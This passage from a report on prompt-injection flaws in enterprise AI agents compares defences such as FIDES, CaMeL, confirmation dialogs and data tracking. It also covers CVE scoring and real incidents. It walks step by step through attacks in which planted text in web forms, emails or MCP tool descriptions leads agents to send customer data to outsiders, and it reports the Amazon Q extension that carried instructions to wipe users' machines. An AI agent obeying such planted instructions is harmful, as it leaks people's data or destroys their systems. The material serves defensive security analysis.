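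Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. No attacker is involved, and the rule still prevents a leak.

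Before the agent takes a consequential action, software checks the action against two rules. The check may require a particular rule or accept either. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls the rules "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action allows an action only if the agent decided on it before any untrusted text entered the model's context. Permitted flow allows the agent to send data only to people who are already allowed to read it.

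The first rule alone would make a mail assistant almost useless if the model read the mail directly, because everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model. It stores each email under a name, which the main model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails. If a user asks for a summary of the three latest emails to be sent to a colleague on Slack, the main model directs each step without seeing any of their text. An instruction planted in an email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or start another action.

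The design works less well when the next step depends on what an email says. For example, if the user wants a calendar event created when somebody has asked for a meeting, the main model needs that information from the email. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the second model answer only yes or no, which leaves an attacker almost no room to insert an instruction.

CaMeL also uses a main model that plans and a second model that reads, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, CaMeL writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, labels data by origin and checks each tool call when it runs. Kolluri and colleagues explain that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES can let the main model read hidden text, but then restricts what the model may do.

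Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that before CaMeL he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on a robust solution to prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) also calls CaMeL an apparently important advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* is more critical of the details. It recommends a purpose-built language with fewer features than Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

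### What the rules stop, and how much work they prevent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. With the GPT-4o model, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent. Only 20 succeeded when a defence made the model discard unneeded tools before starting, so narrower access by itself prevented most of the successful attacks. Against FIDES, 21 attacks succeeded with its checks off and none with them on.

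The simple agent also let none through once it had the same checks, but FIDES can still complete more of its work. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
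| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four task types, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the simple agent with checks, but 34 points fewer than the unprotected one. Travel was the exception to FIDES's lead over the simple agent. Many travel tools are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks did not reduce the simple agent's score, while GPT-4o struggled to work with hidden text. FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

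A better model can't recover all of the lost tasks, because some inherently break the rules. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES blocks them because a rule based on origin can't distinguish a bill with payment instructions from a planted instruction to pay an attacker. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the FIDES and CaMeL papers, put the loss of completed tasks at up to 30% for designs of this kind.

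The finding that no attacks succeeded also needs qualifying. Costa and colleagues checked the benchmark's scoring by hand and did not count attacks that only altered text or led to actions the rules allow, so an attacker could still distort a summary. They also labelled as untrusted every data field that an attack in the benchmark used, so the test contained no labelling mistakes.

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES, a protection against planted text, in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers who write their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that FIDES treats any tool a developer forgets to label as trusted and public. If that tool reads customer email, the protection is lost without warning. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would block more work.

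The release is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Microsoft has also added experimental support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and worked with GitHub on labels for the data that GitHub's MCP server returns. Neither announcement covers Microsoft 365 Copilot or Copilot Studio, where researchers found most of the Microsoft flaws. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's fix for GeminiJack used anything like CaMeL.

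### Should a person approve what the agent does?

Salesforce turned on human confirmation for ten Agentforce actions in August 2025, after Noma reported the ForcedLeak flaw but before it was made public. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list two actions on 14 August, which update a customer's contact details. The eight added on 25 August can create or comment on a support case, cancel an order, arrange a delivery time or reservation, or reset a password. Salesforce gave prompt injection as the reason for both changes and recommended that customers set their own custom actions to ask for confirmation before doing anything sensitive.

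None of the ten actions sends email. Salesforce described the second change as covering all standard actions, but in PipeLeak, which Capsule published the following April, an agent emailed customer records out without anyone's approval. Either the change had not been applied to every standard action, or Capsule's agent used a custom one. Salesforce did not announce its default confirmation step for email until after Capsule's report.

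Salesforce also warned that its service agents would ask for confirmation more often. When an agent serves the public, the customer in the chat is presumably the one who confirms. This protects the customer against text that somebody else planted, but it doesn't protect the company against a dishonest customer, who will agree, as Costello did when he posed as the administrator in ServiceNow.

Salesforce and Microsoft recommend approval for only some agent actions, so they can answer the objection of Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, that an agent that needs approval for everything is hardly an agent. Salesforce's advice covers sensitive actions, and Microsoft (2026), in guidance published in June, recommends approval for high-impact ones such as access to financial data, external sharing and account changes. GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code already works this way, reading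 without approval but requiring it for other tool calls.

The reply is convincing for an assistant that mostly searches and summarises, but weaker for the agents in the Capsule and Zenity attacks, whose main job was to answer strangers. If nearly every task ends with an email to someone outside the company, requiring approval only for sensitive actions means requiring it almost every time. Paz sells a product that replaces many of those approvals with automatic checks, but his objection is fair for this kind of agent.

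Frequent approval requests may also make people careless. Costa and colleagues mention "confirmation fatigue", and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* says having a person approve consequential actions "scales poorly, erodes vigilance". Neither supports the claim with measurements. The risk is plausible, and the "Don't ask again" button in Microsoft's Cowork suggests the company expects some users to tire of the dialogs.

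Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to designs like FIDES, because they compared an agent that worked without human help with an unprotected one that would, in practice, need someone to approve its consequential actions. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed. Adding basic data tracking to a simple agent cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed, because software could verify that many actions were safe. An agent called Prudentia, which takes the rules into account when planning, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

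Part of that gain comes from asking users whether they trust a source instead of asking them to approve each action. If an email lists ten tasks that each require an action, an ordinary agent asks for approval ten times. Prudentia can ask once whether to trust the email and then do all ten. That one answer matters much more, because a user who trusts an email with a hidden instruction has approved everything that follows from it.

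These figures measure how often an agent would ask for approval in tasks with no attack, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would say yes. The figures don't show whether people would notice an attack. As Microsoft suggests, a useful dialog would at least show what the agent is about to share, with whom, and which outside text prompted it. The dialog in Microsoft's FIDES release doesn't do all of this yet. It gives the action and the label that blocked it, and Microsoft lists better explanations as future work.

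### One planted lead, from form to theft

To compare these defences, suppose a sales agent reads new leads from a public web form, can search the whole customer database and can send email, as in PipeLeak.

1. A stranger submits the form with instructions in the description field.
2. An employee asks the agent to process the lead, and the agent reads the description.
3. The model follows the instructions.
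4. The agent retrieves other customers' records.
5. The agent emails them to the attacker.

| Response | Step | Would it stop the theft? | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | 2 | Only if it recognises the text | Loses some genuine enquiries |
| Spotlighting | 3 | Probably not, against a careful attacker | Almost none |
| Access to the current lead only | 4 | Yes | Agent can't check whether the lead is already a customer |
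| Allow-list of web addresses | 5 | No, because the data leaves by email | Agent can't link to unlisted sites |
| Email to colleagues only | 5 | Yes | Agent can't answer leads |
| Human confirmation | 5 | Yes, if the employee reads the request | One approval per email |
| Data tracking | 5 | Yes, if the labels are right | Approval for many replies that follow a database search |

The allow-list would have blocked the image route that ForcedLeak used, but the limit on email recipients would not have. A company that can't predict which route an attacker will choose needs both controls, or one that acts at an earlier step.

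Human confirmation has a good chance of stopping this leak, because the employee asked about one lead and would see an email full of other customers' details addressed to a stranger. It is less likely to work when the employee is handling fifty leads in a day. If the agent starts automatically when somebody submits the form, there may be no employee to ask, so the email has to wait until someone reviews it.

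Data tracking would work much as it does in Microsoft's FIDES example, where a public GitHub issue contains a planted instruction to read a secret file and post its contents. The agent is allowed to read the file, but software then blocks the public comment because the agent holds private data. In the sales case, the lead would be untrusted, and only the stranger who wrote it and the sales staff could read it. Only the sales staff may read the customer records. Once the agent has read both, only the staff may read what it writes, so it can't email the attacker without approval. An acknowledgement written before the agent searches the customer records could go out automatically, because it uses only what the stranger sent.

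The same acknowledgement written after the search would need approval, even if it mentioned no customer, because the software tracks what the agent has read and can't evaluate what the agent writes. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes FIDES conservative. Developers could reduce the problem by having the agent reply before it searches. FIDES runs in Microsoft's own toolkits, so a company using Agentforce could not simply switch it on.

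Of the seven responses, limiting the agent to the current lead is the simplest that doesn't depend on a person or accurate labels. It makes the agent less useful, but ordinary software could make up for much of that by looking up the company name from the form and showing any match to the employee, not the agent. The agent could then answer the stranger without having any other customer's data to send.

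### What customers have to set up themselves

Microsoft's June 2026 guidance uses an attack on a finance agent built in Copilot Studio to show how much depends on customers. The agent checks suppliers' bank details with an outside service, which it reaches through an MCP server. Each tool on the server has a description with instructions for when and how the model should use it. After the company has approved the server, somebody adds an instruction to the description to attach a summary of 30 unpaid invoices to the agent's next request. An analyst then asks a routine question, and the agent sends the summary to the outside service. In some configurations, a change to a description does not trigger a new approval, and with default settings there may be no alert.

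Microsoft says this attack exploits no vulnerability in Copilot, because the weakness comes from the outside tool that the customer connected. It leaves the following to customers:

- **Connectors:** Keep a list of approved MCP servers, turn off the setting that allows all of a server's tools, and require a named owner for every outside server.
- **Tool descriptions:** Review every change as carefully as a change to the agent's own instructions.
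- **Actions:** Require approval for high-impact actions. Salesforce similarly asks customers to set confirmation on their own custom actions.
- **Outgoing data:** Set data loss prevention rules that inspect what the agent puts into each tool call, though such software did not react to ShareLeak.
- **Identity:** Give each agent its own account in Entra, Microsoft's login system, with conditions on when it can sign in.
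- **Logging:** Send records from MCP servers to Microsoft's monitoring software, and set up alerts for unusual behaviour, such as an agent contacting a new address.

Microsoft asks customers to limit both an agent's access and how much it can do unsupervised, since even an agent with few permissions can do harm if it acts alone.

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security company Adversa AI, lists more choices that Copilot Studio leaves to the customer. Web chat does not require users to log in, agents that start on an event or a schedule do not ask before each action, and an outside service that can block suspicious behaviour in real time is off by default. Adversa AI recommends changing all three. It says that requiring a login for web chat would counter the route used in ShareLeak, but that attack came through a SharePoint form, so a login would not have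 helped. Adversa AI also advises that agents that read untrusted text should only be able to email internal recipients, which would have helped.

Adversa AI also suggests turning off the web request action in agents that don't need it. In 2024 a flaw in that action, CVE-2024-38206, let an attacker with an account reach Microsoft's internal infrastructure. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, but only customers know which of their agents need the action.

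Other vendors leave similar decisions to their customers, such as which ServiceNow agents can find each other and which sources Gemini Enterprise can search. This is reasonable, since the customer knows what the agent is for. But Microsoft's guidance alone draws on at least six of its own security products, and its alerts are useful only to a company with someone to read them.

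## How much of the problem do public vulnerability records capture?

Companies checking an agent platform's past flaws usually start with the CVE database, but published accounts show CVEs for only eight of the 20 cases compared earlier. Five concern Microsoft (EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate, ReLeak and ShareLeak). The other three concern ServiceNow (BodySnatcher, the critical flaws of August 2026, and the session takeover, whose CVE covers only part of the problem). The Salesforce, Google, Atlassian and GitHub cases have no CVE.

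The table covers the cases with the fullest public timelines. It also includes CoSnitch, which affected the consumer version of Copilot. NVD is the US National Vulnerability Database, which checks and sometimes rescores the flaws vendors record. A dash means the published accounts give no value.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Time taken | CVE | CVSS score | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | January 2025 | May 2025 | about 5 months | CVE-2025-32711 | 9.3 Microsoft, 7.5 NVD | – |
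| Zenity's customer-service agent (Microsoft) | 21 February 2025 | 24 April 2025 | 62 days | none reported | – | $8,000 |
| GeminiJack (Google) | June 2025 | by November 2025 | up to 5 months | none reported | – | – |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 42 days | none reported | 9.4 Noma | – |
| BodySnatcher (ServiceNow) | 23 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 7 days | CVE-2025-12420 | 9.3 ServiceNow | – |
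| ShareLeak (Microsoft) | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 52 days | CVE-2026-21520 | 7.5 Microsoft | – |
| CoSnitch (Microsoft) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | about 8 months | CVE-2026-24301 | – | – |
| ChatMate (Microsoft) | February 2026 | April 2026 | about 2 months | CVE-2026-32193 | 8.8 | $48,000 |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft) | – | by 4 June 2026 | – | CVE-2026-42824 | 6.5 Microsoft, 7.5 NVD | – |
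| Rovo document attack (Atlassian) | 23 May 2026 | not by 5 August 2026 | over 74 days | none reported | – | – |
| SalesBleed (Salesforce) | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 7 to 11 weeks | none reported | – | – |
| RovoBlast (Atlassian) | – | 8 July 2026 | – | none | – | $6,000 |
| ReLeak, sandbox route (Microsoft) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 days | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6 Microsoft | – |
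| ReLeak, document route (Microsoft) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 days | CVE-2026-124132, reserved | – | – |
| ReLeak, Bing route (Microsoft) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 days | CVE-2026-124115, reserved | – | – |

### What the dates leave out

Some of these intervals depend on the start and end dates used. The 52 days for ShareLeak start when Capsule found the flaw. Counting from 5 December, when Microsoft confirmed it, gives 41. The 42 days for ForcedLeak end when Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs, but it had already corrected its allow-list. The date SearchLeak was reported is not public. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April and published the record on 4 June, so Varonis had presumably reported the flaw by the end of April.

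A similar explanation probably reconciles the two patch dates for ChatMate. Callahan puts the patch in Microsoft's June 2026 security update, while Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* reports that Microsoft completed a server-side fix in April. June may be when Microsoft announced the fix. If so, treating June as the repair date would overstate customers' exposure by two months.

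Fixes can also be partial. According to famesystems, Microsoft quietly released a partial fix for CoSnitch in February 2026, six months before the full one. The CVE record is dated the day of the full fix, so for those six months the database had no entry for a flaw that Microsoft had only partly fixed. Microsoft's first fix for EchoLeak, in April 2025, was also incomplete. Antipov (2026) reported on 1 August that another Copilot flaw was still not fully fixed 144 days after Microsoft had learned of it. Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack on consumer Copilot, took about five months to fix, from August 2025 to 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026).

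The bounties are even harder to compare, because only three amounts are public. Microsoft paid six times as much for ChatMate as for Zenity's attack on the customer-service agent, although ChatMate required an employee to upload a document and Zenity's attack required no action by employees. Microsoft hasn't explained either amount. It may have given more weight to ChatMate's escape from a sandbox to the underlying machine, a kind of flaw cloud companies have long taken seriously, than to the customer data at risk.

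### Why one flaw gets two scores

Microsoft and the NVD rate SearchLeak's severity differently because they disagree on whether an attack requires user interaction. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft's record of the flaw, lists user interaction as "required", while Expert Insights reports that the NVD assessed the flaw as needing none. Both agree that an attacker could exploit it over a network, without special conditions or an account, and that it could expose a great deal of confidential data but would not alter data or put the service out of action.

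Version 3.1 of the CVSS standard turns these inputs into numbers. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the base score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. SearchLeak's impact part is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, where 0.56 stands for a high loss of confidentiality. The exploitability part is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

The three middle factors stand for network access, low complexity and no account. U is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act. So:

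- No user interaction: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.
- User interaction required: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5.

Microsoft's choice to list user interaction as required is the better one, since SearchLeak did not work until the employee clicked a link. The NVD's analysts may not have known that. Microsoft's record has a one-sentence description of the flaw, as command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, and doesn't mention a link. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* (2026) also lists a score of 7.5 with no user interaction, though its summary calls SearchLeak a three-stage attack.

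EchoLeak's scores are further apart, most likely because of two other inputs. Microsoft also scored a later Copilot leak 9.3, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the inputs. They match the ones that give 7.5, with two exceptions. The scope is "changed", meaning that the damage reaches beyond the flawed component, and the attacker can alter a little data as well as read it. Changing the scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the small loss of integrity raises it to 9.3. If Microsoft used the same inputs for EchoLeak and the NVD rejected those two, the scores would be 9.3 and 7.5, as in the table.

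Whether the scope has changed is partly a matter of opinion, because Copilot and the mailbox it reads could count as one Microsoft service or two. Microsoft seems to have been inconsistent, since it treated the scope as changed for the 2025 leak but unchanged for SearchLeak, though both used Copilot to take data from a mailbox. With a changed scope, SearchLeak would have scored 7.4 even with the click counted.

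Disagreements like these are common. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the NVD, compares its own inputs to severity scores with those that vendors submit. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) shows that the two agreed on 262 of 320 inputs, or 81.9%, as of 13 September 2025. Each score has eight inputs, so the check covered 40 flaws and found an average of about one and a half disagreements per flaw. That put Microsoft in the middle of NIST's three grades, the highest of which requires 95% agreement.

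Copies of the same record can also differ. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) gives another Copilot flaw a base score of 6.5 and lists user interaction as required, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) gives it 7.5 and lists none. STAR Labs also shows a "temporal" score of 5.7, which is the base score lowered because a fix exists and no exploit code is known. Under the standard's formula, a base score of 7.5 would give a temporal score of 6.5, and a base score of 6.5 would give 5.7, so the STAR Labs page probably mixes two versions of the record.

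Microsoft also assigns its own severity label, separate from the CVSS score. Its SearchLeak record has the label "Critical" and a score of 6.5, which CVSS calls medium. SearchLeak would rank near the top of a list sorted by Microsoft's label but could fall below hundreds of other flaws in one sorted by CVSS score. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assesses flaws without a numerical score. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824*, CISA judged that SearchLeak could not be automated and gave the attacker only partial control. Such assessments help customers decide how quickly to install a patch, but Copilot's customers had no patch to install.

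ForcedLeak's 9.4 can't be checked in this way. It came with Noma's announcement, and without a CVE the NVD has no record to rescore.

### When a cloud flaw gets a CVE

For most of the CVE system's history, cloud companies published nothing about flaws they had fixed on their own servers unless customers had to do something. According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the reasoning was that customers with nothing to install needed no further information to stay safe. In June 2024, Microsoft said it would start issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't have to act.

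The CVE programme had just changed its rules. The organisations that assign CVE numbers, often the vendors themselves, should now publish a CVE if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if someone other than the vendor has to act or assess the risk. Olson points out that a harmful flaw therefore qualifies even if the vendor has dealt with it alone. But the rule is a recommendation, so a vendor can decline to follow it.

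This policy is why SearchLeak has a public record. Microsoft explains there that it has already fully mitigated the flaw and published the CVE "to provide further transparency". The policy covers critical flaws, so SearchLeak's "Critical" label probably mattered more than its score of 6.5. Three Copilot flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 were also labeled "Critical" and required no customer action, according to Cytex's *Microsoft Zero-Day Wave*.

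Microsoft tags these records "exclusively-hosted-service" so that customers can filter them out. GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) carries the tag. Olson says that some customers don't want to spend time on flaws they can't do anything about. That is understandable, but a customer who uses the filter will also hide most of Copilot's vulnerability history, including SearchLeak.

The policy has not covered everything it seems to include. Microsoft rated Zenity's finding critical and fixed it ten months after the announcement, but neither Zenity nor the press accounts mention a CVE.

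Salesforce's ForcedLeak flaw seems to meet both of the programme's conditions. It exposed customer records, and it required customers to act by adding legitimate addresses to the Trusted URLs list and searching their old leads for planted text. Salesforce doesn't seem to have explained why it issued no CVE. The most likely reason is the older view of cloud flaws, since the company made the main repairs itself. Salesforce had an additional reason in the case of PipeLeak, which it attributed to how the customer had configured the agent.

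ServiceNow, by contrast, does issue CVEs, and issued one for BodySnatcher. It issued none for the default settings that let one agent recruit another, because it considers that behaviour intended. Those settings would otherwise fit the programme's second condition well, since the customer has to assess the risk. But both conditions apply only to vulnerabilities, and in practice the vendor usually decides whether a flaw counts as one.

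GitHub took a similar position on a flaw in Copilot Chat, its coding assistant. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how the name of a file in a software project could carry instructions to the assistant. GitHub replied that this was not a security issue and would not be fixed, because Workspace Trust, a code editor feature that restricts what runs in folders the user has not marked as trusted, should deal with it. A developer who had marked the project as trusted would still have been exposed. Tenable's advisory is the public record of a problem that GitHub does not recognise as a security issue.

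The number of CVEs is also a poor count of flaws, and a vendor that split its reports more finely would appear to have a worse product. SearchLeak combined three weaknesses under one number, and CoSnitch did the same, while Cato's three ReLeak routes have a number each. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers several problems in the business and consumer versions of Copilot, including ways to send data out through a web page preview and plant lasting instructions in the assistant's memory. Microsoft assigned all of them one number, CVE-2026-24299.

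### Who looks, and where

Companies that sell security products or services reported at least 18 of the 20 cases. Their reports serve as advertising, so the companies have reason to choose attacks that make good headlines and to describe them in the strongest terms. The public record therefore shows what is possible in these products but very little about what is typical.

Researchers' choice of targets also affects the record. Seven of the 20 cases concern Microsoft, or nine if GitHub is included, and one concerns Google. Microsoft has paid at least $48,000 for a single Copilot report, gives many of its cloud flaws a CVE that researchers can cite, and has many customers who will read about the flaws. famesystems cites Microsoft's own figure of 30 million paying Copilot users. Researchers have more to gain from studying Copilot than from studying a smaller product whose maker pays nothing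 and publishes nothing, so Microsoft's larger share of the cases is weak evidence that its agents are less safe than Google's or Salesforce's.

Some products let customers build their own agents, and nobody has published a count of how many of those agents have the same combination of access and tools as the ones researchers attacked. A CVE record has no field for it. Varonis tested the product that customers use when it attacked Copilot's enterprise search, but Zenity, Tenable and Noma, in its GitHub test, built the agents they attacked and chose what those agents could read and do. They had little choice, because attacking a real company's agent without permission would be a crime in most countries.

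### What a vendor's confirmation proves

The finders' best answer to the charge of self-interest is that vendors confirmed their results, even though vendors have a commercial interest in making flaws seem small. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour Zenity reported, rated it critical, changed its product and paid for the information. The sceptical writer at Office 365 for IT Pros accepted the finding on the grounds that Microsoft's Security Response Center took it seriously, "so we should too". ServiceNow, Google and Salesforce also changed their products after reports from companies with something to sell.

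Most finders also publish enough for others to repeat the test, which makes outright invention unlikely. Embrace The Red includes videos and a timeline of its dealings with Microsoft, and Varonis describes each stage of CoSnitch. PromptArmor's attack on Rovo has weaker support than most, with no vendor confirmation and no known reproduction.

Both arguments show that an attack worked on the system tested, but not how often it would work or how many companies were exposed. Even Office 365 for IT Pros, a sympathetic publication, had to guess at the repair, saying only that Microsoft had "most likely" fixed Zenity's flaw with a prompt shield.

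Server-side fixes also make the finders' tests impossible to repeat. With software that customers install, anyone can run the attack on the old version years later and check whether the update stops it. Microsoft replaced the vulnerable Copilot for everyone at once. Outsiders can confirm that the published attack no longer works, but they can't study the version it worked on or inspect the repair to see whether a slightly different attack would get around it. ReLeak's Bing route, found after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak, suggests that being unable to inspect a repair can matter a lot.

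### What a lack of reports means

An agent platform with no published flaws may be safe, but it is also possible that no researcher has examined it, that its maker fixes flaws without announcing them, or that its contract forbids customers to test it. Public records rarely show which explanation is correct. For example, Salesforce's Agentforce has had at least three serious flaws reported, but they have no CVEs, so a CVE search that finds nothing can be misleading.

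Delays in publishing details also create gaps. Infosecurity Magazine found that a customer who looked up two of the ReLeak flaws in December 2026 would have seen numbers with no text, weeks after Microsoft had patched both. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Security held back the details of EchoLeak until Microsoft had repaired it, so for about five months only the two companies had any reason to know of it. Holding details back protects customers from copycats, but the public list on any given day therefore omits the flaws that are still open.

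Some records also have no public report explaining the flaw. CVE-2026-42827 and SearchLeak have the same title and one-sentence description, and Microsoft reserved both CVE numbers on the same day. Varonis explained how SearchLeak worked. The record of CVE-2026-42827 doesn't show whether it was another prompt link, a planted email or something else, so a customer can't tell whether its settings would have mattered.

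### Better records

The CVE programme's rule and Microsoft's tag for hosted services are the main improvements so far. Olson encouraged other vendors to consider what the new rule meant for their products, but more than two years later few of the vendors in this report seem to have followed Microsoft's example for flaws in their agents. Atlassian paid for the RovoBlast report in 2026 and fixed the flaw without a CVE, and the accounts of SalesBleed mention no CVE either. Changing "should" to "must" in the rule would help only if somebody other than the vendor could decide what counts as a vulnerability.

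NIST's grading of vendors is meant to reward accurate scoring, and would make scores more comparable if vendors cared about their grades. But NIST has so many vulnerabilities to handle that its analysts will have little time to find out whether a Copilot flaw required the user to click something. Cato Networks, in an announcement for one of its products, cites NIST figures that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The training organisation SANS counted 622 vulnerabilities in one of Microsoft's monthly releases in 2026, and its newsletter lists significant flaws that had not yet reached the NVD.

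Incident databases could cover some of what CVEs miss. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes SearchLeak and also GeminiJack, which seems to have no CVE. But the monitor builds its entries from news coverage, so its coverage is skewed, like the press's, toward attacks with names. The OECD's SearchLeak entry, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), repeats what Varonis and Microsoft had already published. Its summary is marked as AI-generated and carries a warning that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

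A more useful change would be for vendors to add a few facts they already have. Microsoft's SearchLeak record could have given the dates of the report and the repair, noted that the attack needed a click, and named the part of Copilot that Microsoft changed. These details would not help an attacker once the fix is in place. They would have let the NVD score the flaw correctly and told customers whether Microsoft had stopped Bing from fetching outside addresses or had repaired only the step before it.

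## Have attackers used these flaws?

News coverage up to December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case in which an attacker stole a company's data by planting instructions for its AI agent. Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak or ShareLeak, and ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited BodySnatcher. Aim Labs and Cato knew of no victims of the flaws they found in Copilot.

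The finders' statements are weak evidence, because Aim Labs and Cato could see their own test accounts but not other companies' data. A vendor can check all its customers, but what it finds depends on the traces an attack leaves. Someone who used BodySnatcher as Costello did would have left a new administrator account in the customer's installation, which ServiceNow or the customer could look for. A leak through Copilot would have left far fewer traces.

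### What a leak would leave in the logs

EchoLeak's requests to Teams would look ordinary in a company's network logs. Each request's web address contained the stolen data, but browsers encrypt the part of the address after the site's name. Only a company that decrypts its employees' web traffic and logs complete addresses could find the data afterwards. The request from Teams to the attacker's server would appear only in Microsoft's logs.

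Attacks through ReLeak's saved-file and sandbox routes would be even harder to detect from outside Microsoft, because the employee's computer was not involved in sending the data. The file containing the attacker's link might remain in OneDrive or SharePoint, but a security team would need a reason to open it.

Other attacks would leave more evidence for the customer to find. ForcedLeak and GeminiJack made the browser contact the attacker's domain, which would stand out in web logs because employees don't normally visit it. The agents in ShareLeak and PipeLeak sent emails, so the customer's mail system would have a record of each message and its recipient. The customer still has to keep those records long enough and know what to search for. Salesforce had published no advisory about PipeLeak when Capsule made it public, so customers had little reason to look before then.

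Microsoft has a similar problem. The Teams service routinely fetched outside addresses, so a request to an attacker's server would have looked normal until Aim Labs reported the flaw. Microsoft could then search its logs for the pattern, as far back as they went. Its public statements don't appear to explain how it searched or what period it covered. Its claim that no customer lost data is still plausible, because building the attack took a skilled team.

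### Drift: stolen keys instead of planted text

In August 2025, attackers copied customer records from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chatbot that many businesses put on their websites, without tricking its model. Companies had connected Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, to Salesforce with OAuth tokens, which let one application access another without a password. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE, says Salesloft confirmed that attackers had been inside its development platform between March and June 2025. The attackers stole the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications.

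Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and that the theft from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported records in bulk. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that they concentrated on secrets such as keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and Snowflake, a data storage service. Those keys could let them into further systems. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that they also targeted tokens for Drift's other integrations, and that Google advised customers to treat all those tokens as compromised.

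On 20 August Salesloft said it had detected a security issue in Drift and asked customers to reconnect the app to Salesforce, which cancels the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the alert did not indicate that anyone had already stolen the tokens. Google reported the theft on 26 August. Salesforce cut off Drift on 27 August and every other Salesloft app on 28 August.

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce eleven days before the Drift theft began. Both attacks let an outsider get customer records from Salesforce. ForcedLeak needed planted text and a question from an employee. The Drift attackers used the agent's token directly, without going through the agent or an employee, so an injection classifier or a confirmation dialog would not have stopped them. Google and Salesforce both said the theft did not involve a flaw in Salesforce's platform. Narrower access would have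 helped against both attacks, since the Drift attackers could export only what the token could reach.

### Amazon Q: instructions inside the product

A month earlier, an attacker did write instructions for an AI agent and got them into a released version of the extension that adds Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that someone claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media they had proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July 2025 and received administrator credentials. The added instructions went out in version 1.84.0 four days later.

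AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that a GitHub token in the extension's build system had too much access, which let an attacker add code that the next release automatically included. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code started Amazon's command-line AI tool and asked the agent for commands to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

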